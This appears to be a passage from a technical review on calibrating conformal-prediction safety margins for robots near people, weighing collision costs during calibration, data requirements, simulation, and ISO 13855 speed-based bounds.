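All the methods that recalibrate need data from a robot whose margin may still be wrong. In Binny and Dixit's test with two vehicles, 42.5% of runs ended in a collision in the first round, when the robot had no margin, followed by 0%, 6.5% and 2.5% in the next three rounds. With 250 runs per round, those rates imply about 129 collisions before the final margin was ready. Setting the margin once would not reduce collisions during calibration, because all 1,000 calibration runs take place without a margin.

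A wide starting margin avoids most of this, but a target of 90% safety still permits 100 unsafe runs in every round of 1,000. That would be unacceptable if an unsafe run meant a robot arm hitting someone. A stricter target needs more data. The formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to allow for limited data requires almost 15,000 runs per round for a 1% failure probability. An exact binomial calculation, like the one in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, reduces this to about 300.

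Even 300 runs are hard to collect properly. If ten people do 30 handovers each, their errors are closer to ten independent observations than to 300 for predicting how the robot will do with someone new. People also change with repetition, as most did in Khanna and colleagues' handover experiment, so the first and last handovers would not be exchangeable even if the robot's policy stayed fixed.

Engineers can collect some of the data in simulation. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) uses a generative model to help a planner cope with changed environments, and widens the margin to allow for the difference between the model and reality. It reports safe behaviour under several kinds of shift in a crowd simulator. For a robot beside people, engineers would still have to record people with that robot and measure how much the model differs from their real behaviour.

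A safety margin that does not depend on people's intentions avoids most of these difficulties. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares its conformal forecasts of human poses with a model based on the safety standard ISO 13855, which assumes that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. On recorded movements, the conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, which for a sphere would mean about half the radius. However, they rely on people moving as they did in the recordings. The ISO-based regions remain valid if the robot's policy changes, unless someone is startled into moving faster than 2 metres per second.
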